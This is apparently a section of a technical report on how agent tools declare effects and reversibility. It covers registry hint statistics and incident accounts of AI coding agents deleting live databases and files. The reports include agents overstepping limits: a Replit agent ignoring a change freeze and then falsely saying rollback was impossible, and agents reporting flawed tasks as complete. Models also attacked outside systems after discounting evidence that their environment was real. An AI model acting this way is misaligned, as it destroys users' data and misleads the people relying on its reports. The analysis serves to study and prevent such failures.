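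The **expiry** is the earliest time when any part of the undo stops working. Here the copy lasts until 30 June, but the printing company receives the address on 28 June, so the label "reversible" should lapse then.

Confirming that **no outsider has acted on the change** is the hardest requirement, and the recovery tests offer little help because they included no outside observers. A database can often show that nobody has changed a row since the change, but not that nobody has read it. The runtime can check this requirement more reliably if it controls who sees the change, for instance by holding back the export to the printing company.

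A gate can check the saved copy, the authority and the test date before the agent acts. It can't check whether a colleague will later edit the address or an outsider will use it. The runtime has to check for both when it runs the undo, so the label "reversible" is partly a prediction until then.

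## What deployed tools declare, and what incidents show

A gate can use an effect declaration only if someone has written one. To find out how often developers write them, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official Model Context Protocol registry on 27 July 2026. The registry is a public list of servers that offer tools to agents.

### The hints on 98,291 tools

The registry listed 18,688 different servers. Trofimov and Novikov left out about half, which had no remote address, because checking them would have meant running their code. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. The servers that responded returned 98,291 tools in total, with a median of 11 per server.

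A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four of the protocol's hints on every one, so the totals look quite different without it:

| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Destructive hint set, on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
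| Destructive hint set to "true", on a tool not marked read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The destructive hint appears on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools are read-only, and the hint has no meaning for them. Of the rest, about three-quarters are marked "not destructive". These values most need checking, because they can remove a warning.

Many developers vary their hints from tool to tool. Among servers that offer several tools and use hints, 76.7% have more than one combination of hints. But the variation is limited. On the median server that uses hints, a single combination covers 79.4% of the tools.

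Even accurate hints would not fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent Trofimov and Novikov's eight anomalies. The idempotent hint comes closest, but it can't indicate that a tool accepts an idempotency key. A developer can declare the key only among the tool's arguments, so the runtime has to identify it separately for each tool. The open-world hint shows that a call may reach outsiders, but not which shared resource it changes or who can see the effect. No hint covers holding back an effect, compensating for it or ordering it relative to other calls.

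Trofimov and Novikov never called a tool, so their census measures what developers declare, not whether it is true. Some tools may be safer than their hints suggest, for example because they recognize repeated requests internally, but a runtime that relies on the hints can't take advantage of that. The census also gives unused tools the same weight as popular ones.

### Hints compared with recovery classes

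Waghmare and Sufi studied fewer tools in more detail. Their registry assigns 536 tools on 20 servers a Reversibility Class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). For 481 of these tools, they could also verify the hints and convert them into a class.

| Registry class | Tools | Compared | Hints imply the same class | Hints imply a higher class | Hints imply a lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
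| R0: no effect | 333 (62.1%) | 303 | 280 | 23 | 0 |
| R1: restorable | 31 (5.8%) | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2: compensable | 18 (3.4%) | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| R3: hard to recover | 39 (7.3%) | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| R4: irreversible | 115 (21.5%) | 98 | 73 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 536 | 481 | 363 | 85 | 33 |

The hints imply a different class for 118 of the 481 tools, or 24.5%. They imply the same class for 353 of the 401 tools in R0 and R4, the two ends of the scale, but for only 10 of the 80 tools in the three classes in between. Those three classes depend most on how an effect can be repaired, which the hints don't describe.

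If a gate required approval for tools classed R2 or higher, using hints instead of the registry would change its decision for 61 tools. It would require approval for 41 tools that are below R2 in the registry, and it would allow 20 that are R2 or higher to run without approval. Ten of those 20 are in R4, but their hints mark them as read-only. Either the hint or the class must be wrong for these ten, and the comparison can't show which.

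The 24.5% is not an error rate for hints, because the registry's classes can't be assumed correct. Waghmare and Sufi wrote them with AI assistance and still call them drafts. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry classes as R1, but Sufi rated only two tools R1. The differences involved questions such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

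The review suggests that two businesses using the same five classes might label the same tool differently. It does not show that the registry is right half the time. Sufi is one of its authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, some of which contained mistakes. No independent reviewer rated the same tools. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

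The registry's 21.5% for R4 is not a rate of irreversible actions either, since it counts each tool once, however often agents call it.

Research on recovery is also thin. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their June 2026 survey of agents that keep information between sessions, and found 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 with any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became corrupt, or what resources it required. The count of 27 is approximate, because two people who coded a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. The count also includes systems that can only revert a stored fact, so fewer than 27 could undo a payment or a deletion. The survey covers research works, so it doesn't show what share of products have an undo function.

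### A folder that did not exist

Incident reports show what can happen without such declarations and recovery mechanisms. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename a folder and move the files into a new folder inside it. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist, then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete.

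According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, moving the files overwrote all but one of them. The computer probably gave each file the missing folder's name, so each one replaced the one before it.

The agent did check its work, but the check could not reveal the error, because the old folder would be empty whether the files were safe or lost. An effect report on the first command would have shown the difference:

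```
create folder:   failed
evidence:        no such folder, read back after the command
```

A backup would have restored the files, and a move command that could not overwrite existing ones would have prevented most of the loss. Access limits would not have helped much, since Gupta wanted the agent to move them. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position should attempt a repair, because it is still wrong about the state of the files.

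### Live systems taken for disposable ones

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when the agent began destroying the live system, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to erase the live system instead of only cleaning up duplicates.

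The record lacked an entry identifying what the agent was about to delete, such as "live database, in use". The runtime would have had to get this from the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, because the information on the laptop was wrong. Grigorev recovered the data with the provider's help. He later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes. Claude Code can ask for permission before certain actions. If such a request had identified the database as live, Grigorev would have had a chance to stop the deletion.

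A similar mistake destroyed the database of a personal web project in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the developer's account on Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure using the database toolkit Prisma. One argument specifies a "shadow" database, which Prisma wipes and rebuilds for the comparison. The agent entered the live database's address for that argument.

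Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared completely because the files Prisma used to rebuild the database structure were out of date. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

The command's name suggests a harmless comparison, so a label based on the name would have missed the danger. A rule that looked at the arguments could have produced this entry before the call:

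```
prisma migrate diff
  effect:   erases the database named as "shadow"
  target:   live database, 22 tables
  undo:     backups, incomplete
```

Giving the agent a read-only login to the live database would have been simpler and more reliable, because the reset would have failed even with the wrong address. Backups recovered only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild some of the site's content.

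An attempted undo can also cause damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to reverse an error.

### A test copy linked to the live files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-option data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent finished ten repair tasks without trouble. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

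The agent wrote a cleanup script that followed the junctions, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) puts the total at about 55,550 deleted files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed to go. The other 48,218 were live. A preview that followed each junction to its real location could have shown this:

```
delete old test copy (preview)
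  inside the test copy:       about 7,300 files
  reached through junctions:  48,218 live files
  undo:                       Git's stored copies, also due for deletion
```

The last line matters because the script deleted the stored file contents that Git needed for recovery. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files. A label such as "reversible, from Git" would have looked correct until the script ran. An effect record should therefore include the saved copy's location, and a gate should not rely on a copy that the same call could destroy.

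A backup on another machine would have protected the files even if nobody had noticed the junctions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of such a backup. Read-only access to the live folder would have prevented the deletion.

A user of OpenAI's Codex reported a similar loss, of about 240 GB, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. Ordinary folders on that computer also pointed to another drive.

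### A deletion wrongly described as permanent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on all changes was in force. The agent told Lemkin that rollback would not work. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* quotes his later post: "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

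The missing entry here was for an undo that worked. Falsely claiming that a loss is permanent can also do harm, because the user may start rebuilding by hand or overwrite the copy that could have restored the data. The evidence for the undo field in this case would be the platform's own list of saved versions.

A better record would probably not have prevented the deletion, since the agent already had instructions not to act without approval. Preventing it would have required enforcing the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

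### Real systems taken for simulated ones

An agent can also be wrong about whether its effects are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

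An effect record based on the testers' description would have repeated their mistake by listing every effect as simulated. An entry taken from the network connection, such as "destination: public internet", would have contradicted that description. But the models already had some evidence of this kind and discounted it, so the entry would have been more useful to a gate than to the models. Blocking outside connections would have protected better, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the contradiction.

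### What incident reports cannot show

These reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many similar commands agents ran without harm. They also skew towards sudden, dramatic losses, such as the 48,000 files that disappeared in just over 100 seconds, according to the headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A duplicate refund is unlikely to make the news, and the business may not notice it either, since agents in Li's experiments usually reported tasks with such errors as complete.

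The causes are also uncertain. Most of these accounts rest on one person's story, and the original posts about Gemini CLI and the 48,000 files are no longer online. Retellings also differ in their details. Vanlightly describes the Gemini files as deleted one by one, while the AI Incident Database describes them as overwritten. An agent's own explanation, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, is weak evidence because a model can produce one whether or not it describes what led to the commands.

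Agents are sometimes blamed for things they did not do. One developer reported that Claude Code was repeatedly discarding unsaved changes to a project, then found that the cause was a separate tool the developer had built and left running. Nolan reports that, after a series of outages at Amazon, internal documents seen by reporters listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

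Incident reports also leave out the harm that a gate, an access limit or a careful user prevented, since people rarely post publicly about a refused deletion. The suggestions above about which record entry or limit would have helped are therefore judgements about single cases. Testing them would require logs from businesses that use such checks, including the calls their gates refused and what the agents did next.
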